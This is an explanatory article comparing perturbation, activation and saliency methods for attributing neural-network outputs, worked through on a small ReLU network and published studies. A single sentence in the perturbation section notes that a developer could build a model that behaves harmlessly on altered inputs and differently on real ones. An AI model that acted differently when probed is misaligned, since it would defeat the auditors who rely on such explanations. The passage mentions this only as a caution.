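# Perturbation, activation and saliency methods for explaining neural networks, compared on the same models

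## What the three families of methods measure

Attribution methods explain a single output of a trained neural network. If a network labels a photograph "greyhound", an attribution method gives each pixel, or each unit inside the network, a number for how much it contributed to that label. Developers use these numbers to track down a model's mistakes, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to an automated diagnosis. Most of the dozens of existing methods belong to one of three families. Perturbation methods change part of the input (or of the network's internal state) and measure how the output changes. Saliency methods send derivatives or similar scores backwards from the output. Activation methods read the values at one of the network's internal layers, often weighting them by their importance for the output.

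Two methods can give quite different results for the same network and image. Some of the difference comes from faults in the methods, but some would remain even if every method worked perfectly, because the families measure different quantities. A network with three inputs is enough to show this.

### The common setting

A neural network computes its output in successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Very often that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's output for a given input is its activation. Most of the comparisons used convolutional networks, image classifiers that repeat the same small calculation at every position in the image. The activations from each such calculation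 form a grid, or feature map, with high values where some pattern appears. At the end, the network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a last step converts into a probability. The gradient of a logit lists its rate of change with respect to each input value.

In this section, x = (x1, ..., xn) is the input, f(x) is the score being explained, and a = (a1, ..., an) is the attribution, where ai is the contribution of xi. Most methods also need a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by analogy with how people assign blame. When people hold one thing responsible for an outcome, they compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, the paper suggests a black image as the baseline.

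### One small network, several correct answers

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden units h1 and h2, and one output y:

h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

y = 1 − h1 + 0 × h2

The output is therefore y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The part with x1 and x2 comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017); the third input is an addition. For inputs of zero or more, y equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so either input alone can bring y to its maximum. x3 affects h2 but not the output, because h2 has an output weight of zero.

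Let the input be (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). Then y is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

| Measurement | Question | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How does y respond to a tiny change here? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | How far does y fall if this input alone goes to 0? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | What does this input add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
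| Integrated gradients | What does this input add along a straight path from the baseline? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probe on h1 and h2 | How often can a classifier recover this input from the hidden layer? | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The gradient is zero because the expression inside the first ReLU equals −1 at this point, so a small change to any input leaves h1 at 0. Removing x1 raises that expression only to 0, so h1 stays at 0. These two rows match only because of the point chosen. At (0.8, 0.8, 1), the gradient is still zero for every input, but removing x1 lowers y by 0.2.

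Removing x1 and x2 together reduces y from 1 to 0. A perturbation method that removes inputs one at a time therefore measures no effect, while one that removes them in pairs measures the full drop, and both results are accurate descriptions of the network's behaviour. Such cases are common in images. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable with any single pixel missing but much less so without a wheel.

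Shapley values deal with groups by averaging. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in a random order. Credit each input with the change in the output at the moment it arrives, then average over all possible orders. Three inputs have six orders. In three of them x1 arrives before x2 and raises y from 0 to 1; in the other three it arrives after x2 and adds nothing. Its average is 0.5, and so is that of x2, while x3 never adds anything. In symbols, with v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are present,

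ai = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The scores always add up to the difference between the output with every input present and the output with none, which is 1 here. The idea usually goes by the name SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced that name and proposed Shapley values as a common measure that several existing methods approximate.

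Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gives the same numbers in this example. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance xi − xi′. Over the first half of the line y rises with slope 1 in both x1 and x2, and over the second half it is flat, so each average is 0.5. The two methods can also give different results. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, which is the smaller input all along the line, whereas Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

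The last row of the table covers probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If the network receives every combination of zeros and ones equally often, a probe trained on h1 and h2 can recover x3 every time, because h2 equals x3. It can recover x1 at most 75 per cent of the time. When h1 is 1, both x1 and x2 must be 0, but when h1 is 0, three combinations remain, and x1 is 1 in two of them. The hidden layer thus holds complete information about the one input that the output does not depend on, and only partial information about the two that determine it. Probe accuracy correctly measures what the layer contains, but using it to rank the inputs by their effect on the output would reverse their order of importance.

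Some activation methods guard against this by weighting each activation by its gradient. At (1, 1, 1), h2 then correctly scores 1 × 0 = 0. But h1 also scores 0 × (−1) = 0, even though y stays at 1 because h1 is off. A score built from activations at a single input tends to miss units that matter because they are off, unless it compares their activations with baseline values.

### Tiny changes, whole contributions and what absence means

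The difference between the gradient and the baseline methods is easiest to see in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so anyone with new money should put it into the second investment. But suppose an investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The first investment would then account for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for only 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the shares of the total a global one, and they think people usually want the global kind from an explanation. (Both kinds concern a single input; "global" here does not mean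 a summary over a whole dataset.) A later paper, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), concludes from this distinction that researchers should compare the two kinds separately.

A global attribution that gives each input one score cannot record how inputs interact, so it may not correctly predict the effect of removing several inputs together. In the three-input network, predicting every removal correctly would require a1 = 0, a2 = 0 and a1 + a2 = 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from one-at-a-time removal and four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, add up correctly for every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

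The same paper shows the effect in a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The experimenters ranked the pixels of an image of a zero by one-at-a-time removal and again by integrated gradients, then blanked pixels in each order and measured the score. The removal ranking had more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients ranking had more. That is only one image, but in their wider tests on image and text models, scores from single removals also predicted the effect of removing a set less well as the set grew, except where a model was nearly linear.

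Shapley values also depend on how an absent input is defined. The values above set an absent input to its baseline value. Another version averages the output over the training examples that share the values of the inputs still present, and it can assign a nonzero value to an input the network does not use. Suppose the training data for the three-input network consist of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in equal numbers. With no input known, the average output is 0.5. Once any one input is known to be 1, the example must be (1, 1, 1) and the output 1. The first input added therefore receives the whole increase of 0.5, and averaging over all orders gives each input one sixth, including x3. This value correctly measures what an observer who knows the data learns from x3, but it does not measure the network's use of x3, which is zero.

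Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same behaviour outside toy examples. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it ignored seven of its ten inputs. The version that averages over the data still gave those seven nonzero scores, while the baseline version gave them zero. If a model ignored a forbidden attribute, an auditor using the data-averaging version would wrongly conclude that the model used it.

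### Names and borderline cases

The field's vocabulary is confusing. Used loosely, "saliency map" means any heatmap over an image, whatever method produced it. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applies "saliency methods" to perturbation methods as well as gradient methods, and Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for roughly the same kind of picture. Ancona and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "saliency maps" for one early technique that takes the absolute value of the gradient. From here on, "saliency" refers to the family of methods that propagate gradients or relevance scores backwards from the output, which is narrower than the loose usage and somewhat wider than Ancona's.

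The meaning of "activation method" depends on the kind of model. For image classifiers it usually means class activation maps, which add up a layer's feature maps, weighted by how much each matters for a class, to produce an attribution over regions of the image. For language models the typical activation methods are probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Both methods describe what a layer represents, and connecting that to a particular output takes a further step. The x3 result shows the risk of skipping that step, which is greater for probes than for class activation maps, because the maps' weights have some link to the output.

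Many activation methods are hybrids because they compute those weights with a technique from another family. Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation method, takes its weights from gradients. Score-CAM runs the network on masked copies of the image and takes its weights from the resulting scores, which is a form of perturbation. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, put both in an activation-based family, alongside a backpropagation-based and a perturbation-based one, and Stassin and colleagues divide the field in nearly the same way. *Saliency Maps* uses only two families and counts Grad-CAM as gradient-based. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise treat class activation maps as attribution only to the extent that they derive from gradients.

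Both groupings are valid, but the three-way division suits a comparison better. Grad-CAM, like Score-CAM, uses a weighted sum of coarse feature maps. This sum shapes Grad-CAM's output more than anything else, and in practice its heatmaps look little like a raw gradient. Because studies group Grad-CAM differently, a finding about "gradient-based methods" may or may not include it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

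When several numbers are defensible, choosing the method whose heatmaps look most sensible is a mistake, because a sensible heatmap may not reflect how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

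An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions as a result. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

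Ordinary trained networks have no list of correct attributions to mark the methods against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need the explanation. Labels for what a person would look at do not help either, because the model may solve the task differently or get it wrong, in which case a faithful explanation should look strange. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a standard image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of ramen "soup bowl". SmoothGrad, a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, marked the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM marked the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. The network might have relied on either set of regions, and nobody can tell which by looking.

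Experiments on the network have a related problem. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated three causes of a bad result: a faulty attribution method, a model that itself behaves badly, and artefacts of altering the input. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building networks in which some inputs cannot reach the output, as x3 cannot here, but such networks are special cases.

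Even complete knowledge of a model does not settle which attribution is correct. We know the formula of the three-input network, and it still does not single out one row of the table as the attribution. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. That seems right when nobody has specified what the attribution should explain, but too generous once someone has. If the question is what set off the alarm, (0, 0, 0) is a wrong answer, even though it is an accurate gradient.

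Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since every explanation simplifies and there is always an input on which it fails. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. For example, on the small network, single removals, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input differ only where the ReLU is flat. In the region where x1 + x2 is below 1, the output is x1 + x2, and all four methods return 0.3, 0.4 and 0 at (0.3, 0.4, 1).

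## How perturbation methods work and where they fail

Most perturbation methods need only a network's outputs. An experimenter changes the image, runs the network again and compares the two scores, so the procedure works on any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. But an ordinary network needs a value at every pixel, so an experimenter who wants to remove a dog's face from a photograph has to replace it with other pixel values.

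Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, derive 26 existing methods from three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain (such as the score for one image or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarize the effects. Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP and mask optimization all explain the score for one image, so they do not differ in the second choice. For images, how a method groups pixels into parts matters more than which behaviour it explains. The three practical decisions are therefore which parts to remove, what to put in their place, and how to turn the changes in the output into an attribution.

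### Five methods, step by step

An image is divided into n regions, and N is the full set of these regions. As in the Shapley formula, v(S) is the score when only the regions in S keep their original pixels.

Occlusion removes one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The attribution is the drop in the score:

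ai = v(N) − v(N without i).

In one photograph, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The method takes n + 1 model calls, where n is the number of positions of the square. A 32-pixel square moved across a 224-pixel image has 49 positions with steps of 32 pixels, 169 with steps of 16 pixels, and 37,249 with steps of one pixel.

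RISE hides about half of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start from a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the image by it. After K such masks, a pixel's attribution is

a(pixel) = [ 1 / (K × average mask value) ] × sum over k of f(image × Mk) × Mk(pixel).

This is the average score of the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. In terms of regions, ai is the mean of v(S) over random sets S that contain i. Each mask requires one model call. Petsiuk and colleagues used the method to investigate why a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map highlighted the one black sheep.

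LIME also removes several regions at a time, usually superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then fits a linear model to the results by choosing a constant b0 and a weight bi for each region that minimize

sum over sampled sets S of π(S) × [ b0 + (sum of bi for all i in S) − v(S) ]² + Ω(b).

Here π(S) sets how much each sample counts, and Ω is a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The attribution ai is the fitted weight bi. Each sample requires one call to the model.

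KernelSHAP makes the same fit without the penalty and with a particular choice of sample weights:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full set, which in practice means that the fit must match v exactly at both. If the fit includes every possible set, the weights bi equal the Shapley values. With 49 regions that would take 2^49 calls, about 563 trillion, so KernelSHAP works from a sample.

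Covert and colleagues proved that changing the sample weights turns the same fit into other methods. Weighting only the full image and the images with one region missing gives occlusion. Weighting all sets of regions equally gives the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which is the mean score with a region present minus the mean score with it absent. RISE computes only the mean score with the region present.

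Mask optimization searches for one small set of regions that matters. Meaningful Perturbations (2017) minimizes v(N without S) + λ|S| to find the smallest deletion that ruins the score. Its successor, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the size of S and maximizes v(S). Trying every mask is infeasible, since even 64 regions contain 4.4 billion sets of eight. Both methods therefore allow mask values between 0 and 1, so that gradients through the network can improve the mask step by step. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, and the experimenter needs access to the network's internals.

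Some methods also search without gradients. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the score most at each step, which takes up to 2,080 calls to rank 64 regions and can miss regions that only help in combination. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead draw many masks of a fixed size, keep the best ones and make their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. The number of calls is the number of rounds times the number of masks per round, however many regions there are.

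The three-input network from earlier, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows how much the summaries alone can differ. In the table below, each input is a region with the value 1, and removing it sets it to 0. Methods that normally sample sets of regions instead average over all eight possible sets.

| Method | Model calls | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | one per mask | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
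| LIME, equal sample weights, no penalty | one per sample | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | one per sample | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest set whose removal brings y to 0 | two passes per step | in | in | out |
| Smallest set that keeps y at 1 | two passes per step | either one | either one | out |

RISE gives x3 a score of 0.75, although the output does not depend on it, because 0.75 is the average output over all the masks. Therefore, only the differences between pixel scores in a RISE map are informative.

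### When the altered image is unlike anything in training

All these calculations assume that the network's output for the altered image is still meaningful, and that the replacement represents the absence of the original content without adding evidence of its own.

A network trained on ordinary photographs won't necessarily respond sensibly to photographs with grey squares in them. If a square covers a dog and the score drops, the cause may be the missing dog or the square itself. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may report a balloon when an oval piece of an image is restored on a plain background, because the alteration itself creates evidence. They also warn that when pixels are masked independently, slight changes in their values can change the score a great deal, which is one reason they use smooth masks. Mask optimization is probably the most exposed to this problem, because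 it searches for the mask that changes the score most, even if the change comes from an artefact.

Softer replacements can leave the feature partly in place. Blurring avoids hard edges, but Covert and colleagues point out that large smooth objects such as mountains survive it. Experimenters can also fill the gap with a generative model, but a good one might reconstruct the dog's head from its body. The head would then get a low score because the replacement was too similar to the original.

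Covert and colleagues prefer to average the output over all the contents that could plausibly fill the gap, given what remains visible, because they show that no other kind of removal is consistent with the laws of probability. That is a strong argument if the aim is to learn what information each region carries, but a weaker one for an audit, because this averaging gave credit to the unused x3. The average is also hard to compute for images. Another remedy is to train the network on inputs with missing parts from the start, so that it learns to treat blanks as missing information, but this does not help explain a network that already exists.

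A developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs to deceive people, by building a model that behaves harmlessly on altered inputs and differently on real ones.

### The replacement can decide the result

An illustrative example shows how far the baseline matters, even with an output that depends on only two patches. Suppose a detector responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, with the score ReLU(bright − dark). The dark patch has brightness 0.1 and the bright one 0.9, so the score is 0.8. Occlusion with three different colours gives these attributions:

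| Replacement | Dark patch | Bright patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | 0.8 | −0.1 |

When the patches are covered with black squares, the bright patch gets all the credit and the dark patch counts slightly against the detection. White squares reverse this, and grey squares split the credit evenly. Every score is a correct measurement of the same detector. A patch that already has the replacement colour would score exactly zero, however much the detector relied on it.

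Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, found reversals of this kind in a U-Net trained to detect floods. A U-Net is a convolutional network that labels every pixel, here as water or background. The training data were satellite radar images of eleven floods, drawn from a set of about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels. They perturbed patches of 32 × 32 pixels and measured how much each perturbation changed the water probability in the rest of the area that the model had labelled as water. They compared five replacements for the patches: the lowest value in the image channel, the average background value, a random constant based on the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels, shuffled.

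On images with wide rivers and a lot of water, filling patches with the average background value made water count for the prediction and background count against it. Shuffling the pixels within each patch reversed both signs. Filling patches with the lowest value made both mostly count for the prediction, background more than water. Schlegel and Hänsch explain that water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch of dry land with the lowest value makes it look like water. Shuffling preserves a patch's brightness but breaks up any shoreline inside it, and the maps made by shuffling mainly highlighted the edges of the water.

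The other three replacements gave similar maps. Most of the dataset is background, so a random constant or a patch from another image usually amounts to background too. Their agreement is therefore closer to a single confirmation than to three independent ones.

The experimenters also sorted the images into five groups. With the average background value, water supported the prediction in some groups and counted against it in others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted the images partly by their average water score. The reversals between replacements do not have this problem, since they occur on the same images.

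Schlegel and Hänsch do not name a generally best replacement value, and their results would not support one. They tested the maps by deleting regions in the order each map ranked them and tracking how well the model still found the water. On the wide-river images, the maps made with the average background value did well. The accuracy measure fell to about 0.3 after 30 per cent of the deletions, whereas with the lowest-value maps it only began to fall noticeably after about 70 per cent. However, the test deleted water by painting it with the image's average background value, which is nearly the same operation that produced those maps. Schlegel and Hänsch had first tried random noise, but the model labelled the noise as water wherever they put it.

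### The regions matter more than the formula

Patch size also changes the maps. In the flood study, the patches measured 8, 32 or 128 pixels across. Larger patches got larger scores because they destroyed more of the image. A large square over a narrow river gave water and land a single score. Superpixels that followed the river separated the two better, as did small patches, but 8-pixel squares without overlap require 4,096 positions per image, compared with 16 for 128-pixel squares.

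Researchers often choose the patch size by eye. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the activation method of that name, compares occlusion maps for six patch sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels in an appendix and chooses 35 × 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. This is a sensible way to make a readable picture, but it does not show which size produces the map that best describes the network.

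Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* ..., tested which design choice in these methods matters most. They combined different ways of dividing an image into regions, sampling schemes, sample sizes and summary formulas into more than 300 procedures. They ran these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using close to a billion model calls. To score a map, they blanked out the image in ten steps, once starting with the pixels the map ranked least important and once with those it ranked most important. The score is the average class probability in the first run minus that in the second, so higher is better.

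The table gives these scores in per cent, averaged over all the settings that a row does not specify. "Average drop" is the average fall in output across the samples that lack a region. Each of the other columns uses only the summary formula of the method named in its heading.

| Setting | Average drop | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
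| Superpixels, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, smoothed scores per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
| 50 random samples | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random samples | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random samples | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

On the square grid, the four formulas differ by at most 1.4 points. Switching to superpixels with smoothed scores adds 2.7 to 3.8 points with every formula. Differences between LIME and RISE as complete packages may therefore mostly reflect their regions and sample sizes. When Pihlgren and Främling varied the regions separately, superpixels improved the results of every formula, including RISE's, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had attributed LIME's inferior maps to its reliance on superpixels.

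The test behind these scores replaces pixels with an average colour, much as the methods do, so a map could score well partly because the test and the method share the same artefacts. Pihlgren and Främling also note that it is unknown whether a higher score makes a map more useful to people.

### Redundant parts, sampling noise and shared masks

Occluding larger regions can reduce the redundancy problem if the redundant parts are next to each other. If a photograph shows two dogs at opposite ends, occlusion can still miss both, as it missed x1 and x2 in the three-input network. Optimizing for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the label may instead mark one dog and leave the other blank, wrongly suggesting that the second is irrelevant.

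LIME and KernelSHAP divide the credit between the dogs, but the Shapley values of x1 and x2 are the same whether either input is enough on its own or the output needs both. Occlusion distinguishes these cases, giving 0 and 0 when either is enough and 1 and 1 when both are needed, but neither pair adds up to the total of 1. Using Shapley values and occlusion together can show more about whether a part is redundant or necessary than using either one alone.

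With a fixed replacement colour, occlusion always returns the same map. Maps from RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP vary with the random samples drawn, and halving the random error takes about four times as many samples. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, RISE's formula improved from 16.0 with 50 samples to 22.9 with 400 and 25.6 with several thousand. LIME's and SHAP's formulas dropped to 6.8 with 50 samples, probably because estimating about 49 weights and a constant from 50 numbers left no spare samples to average out the noise.

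The choice of samples matters too. By default, KernelSHAP begins with images that have very few regions removed or very few left. With 49 regions, there are 2,452 images with at most two removed or at most two left, so a budget of 8,000 never gets beyond three removed or three left. Pihlgren and Främling compared a similar scheme with removing each region at random with a probability of one half. At the largest sample sizes, SHAP's formula scored 24.0 with random removal and 18.8 with the ordered scheme. This does not mean that random removal estimates the Shapley values better, because the Shapley weights put the most emphasis on nearly full and nearly empty images, which random removal hardly ever produces. More accurate Shapley values may simply not score higher on this test.

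RISE has one more source of error, which extra samples do not remove. On a 224-pixel image with a 7 × 7 grid, each cell of the mask is 32 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always hidden or visible together. Suppose the output depends on a single pixel p at the centre of a cell and equals c × M(p), where M(p) is the mask's value there. The RISE score of any other pixel q is then

c × E[ M(p) × M(q) ] / E[M],

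where E stands for the average over all masks. If each cell is visible half of the time, and leaving aside the random shift, p itself scores c. A pixel 16 pixels to the side, on the border with the next cell, scores 0.75c, and one at the next cell's centre scores 0.5c, the level of the irrelevant background. The border pixel thus receives half of the credit that p has above the background, although it has no effect on the output.

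For larger objects, this spreading may do little harm. When Pihlgren and Främling applied the same kind of smoothing to the other formulas, the average score rose for every combination of regions and formula they tried. On the square grid, it rose from 14.9 to 16.5 with LIME's formula and from 14.5 to 16.4 with SHAP's.

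## How saliency methods work and where they fail

A perturbation method needs at least one new run of the network for every change it tests. A saliency method scores all the inputs together, usually with one forward and one backward pass, because it uses the network's weights to calculate the effect of a small change instead of measuring it. Saliency methods therefore need little computation, but they don't remove any inputs, so each method needs an assumption to turn the slopes it calculates into contributions.

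### One backward pass

The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the score with a signal of 1 and working towards the input. It multiplies the signal by the weight at each connection, and by 1 at each ReLU if the unit is on or 0 if it is off. Where several routes meet, it adds the results. In the three-input network at (0.3, 0.4, 1), h1 is on, so the signal of −1 that reaches it passes through the ReLU unchanged and becomes 1 at both x1 and x2. The signal at h2 is zero, so x3 gets zero. One pass produces the whole gradient, (1, 1, 0). A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and still needs only one backward pass, whereas removing each value separately would take 150,529 model calls.

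The plain gradient uses this result directly:

ai = ∂f/∂xi.

For an image, experimenters usually add up the absolute values over the three colour channels. Gradient × input multiplies by the input value:

ai = xi × ∂f/∂xi.

For SmoothGrad, with m noisy copies of the input, the formula is

ai = (1/m) × sum over k of ∂f(x + noise k)/∂xi.

For integrated gradients it is

ai = (xi − xi′) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xi dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

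The other three methods change the backward pass itself. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, z′ its value at the baseline, and R the signal that arrives from above. Guided backpropagation lets R through only if both z and R are positive, and blocks it otherwise. DeepLIFT, which comes from the paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the ReLU's slope with its average slope between baseline and input,

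[ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)] / (z − z′),

and multiplies the final result by xi − xi′. This is its "Rescale" version; another version treats positive and negative contributions separately.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down shares of the output instead of slopes. Each unit j divides its relevance Rj among the units i below it, according to how much each contributed to its weighted sum zj. With ai for the activation of unit i and wij for the weight between them, the ε-rule is

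Ri = sum over j of [ ai wij / (zj + ε × sign(zj)) ] × Rj,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Other rules favour positive contributions. The γ-rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before it computes the shares. The αβ-rule divides α × Rj among the positive contributions and −β × Rj among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. For a unit that receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 2, the rules give:

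| LRP rule | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε (with ε near zero) | 3 | −1 |
| γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, so keeping total relevance constant does not determine which rule to use. The version with α = 1 and β = 0 is also called the z⁺-rule, and the γ-rule approaches it as γ grows.

The next table lists each method's main assumption and its result for the three-input network at (1, 1, 1). Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0, 0). All seven methods give x3 a score of zero.

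| Method | Assumption | Backward passes | x1 and x2, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope at the input stands for importance | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | The slope at the input holds all the way to zero | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.5 | The typical slope nearby is what matters | m | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | A straight path from the baseline is a fair route | m | 0.5 |
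| Guided backpropagation | Negative signals can be dropped | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | Average slopes can be chained layer by layer | 1 | 0.5 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Shares of each weighted sum are shares of the output | 1 | 0 |

### Flat regions and blocked signals

Four of the seven methods give x1 and x2 scores of zero, although the two inputs together raise y from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a requirement, called sensitivity, that rules out this failure. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this requirement wherever the output has levelled off. A confident classifier's output may well have levelled off, and the gradient then depends on whatever minor features the output still changes with.

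SmoothGrad gives a nonzero score only if its noise moves some copies of the input out of the flat region. In the three-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 brings x1 + x2 below 1 in about 8 per cent of the copies, which explains the score of 0.08. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives a score of practically zero, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.24. The score therefore depends heavily on the noise level, which has nothing to do with the network.

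LRP's ε-rule does not avoid this flat region, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit both LRP and DeepLIFT with avoiding such regions because they use a reference point. The rule's reference for every hidden unit is zero, but h1 is 1 at the actual baseline and off at the input. LRP therefore assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula for y and nothing to the inputs.

Guided backpropagation can also miss an input that affects the output, even outside a flat region. Suppose an output equals x1 − 1 − x2 at the input (3, 1), where x2 passes through its own ReLU. Raising x2 lowers the output by the same amount, but x2 scores zero because the method blocks the negative signal that reaches its ReLU. Evidence against a class can therefore disappear from the map.

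### Noise in deep networks

Gradient maps often look like scattered dots on large image classifiers. Ancona and colleagues found that on the image classifier Inception V3, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the ε-rule were all poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The same methods did much better on smaller models.

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at edges, and a deep network can have many small pieces with very different slopes. For example, a function of one pixel could equal x plus a tiny zigzag that rises with slope 5 for 0.001 units and then falls with slope −5 for 0.001 units. The function stays within 0.005 of x, yet its gradient jumps between 6 and −4. The gradient is correct, but it describes changes smaller than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. SmoothGrad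 with noise much wider than each zigzag returns about 1, and the average slope that integrated gradients computes from 0 to 1 is also about 1.

LRP's developers claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that LRP avoids the noise found in gradient maps because it does not rely on gradients. This cannot be true of every LRP rule, since the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network. The γ-rule and the αβ-rule do produce cleaner maps, but they do this by treating positive and negative contributions unequally, which has its own drawback.

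### Completeness, paths and baselines

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference the model made:

sum of all ai = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the three-input network, the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 add up to the change in output, 1 − 0. Completeness also holds at (0.8, 0.8, 1). The path leaves the sloping part after 62.5 per cent of its length, so x1 and x2 each score 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

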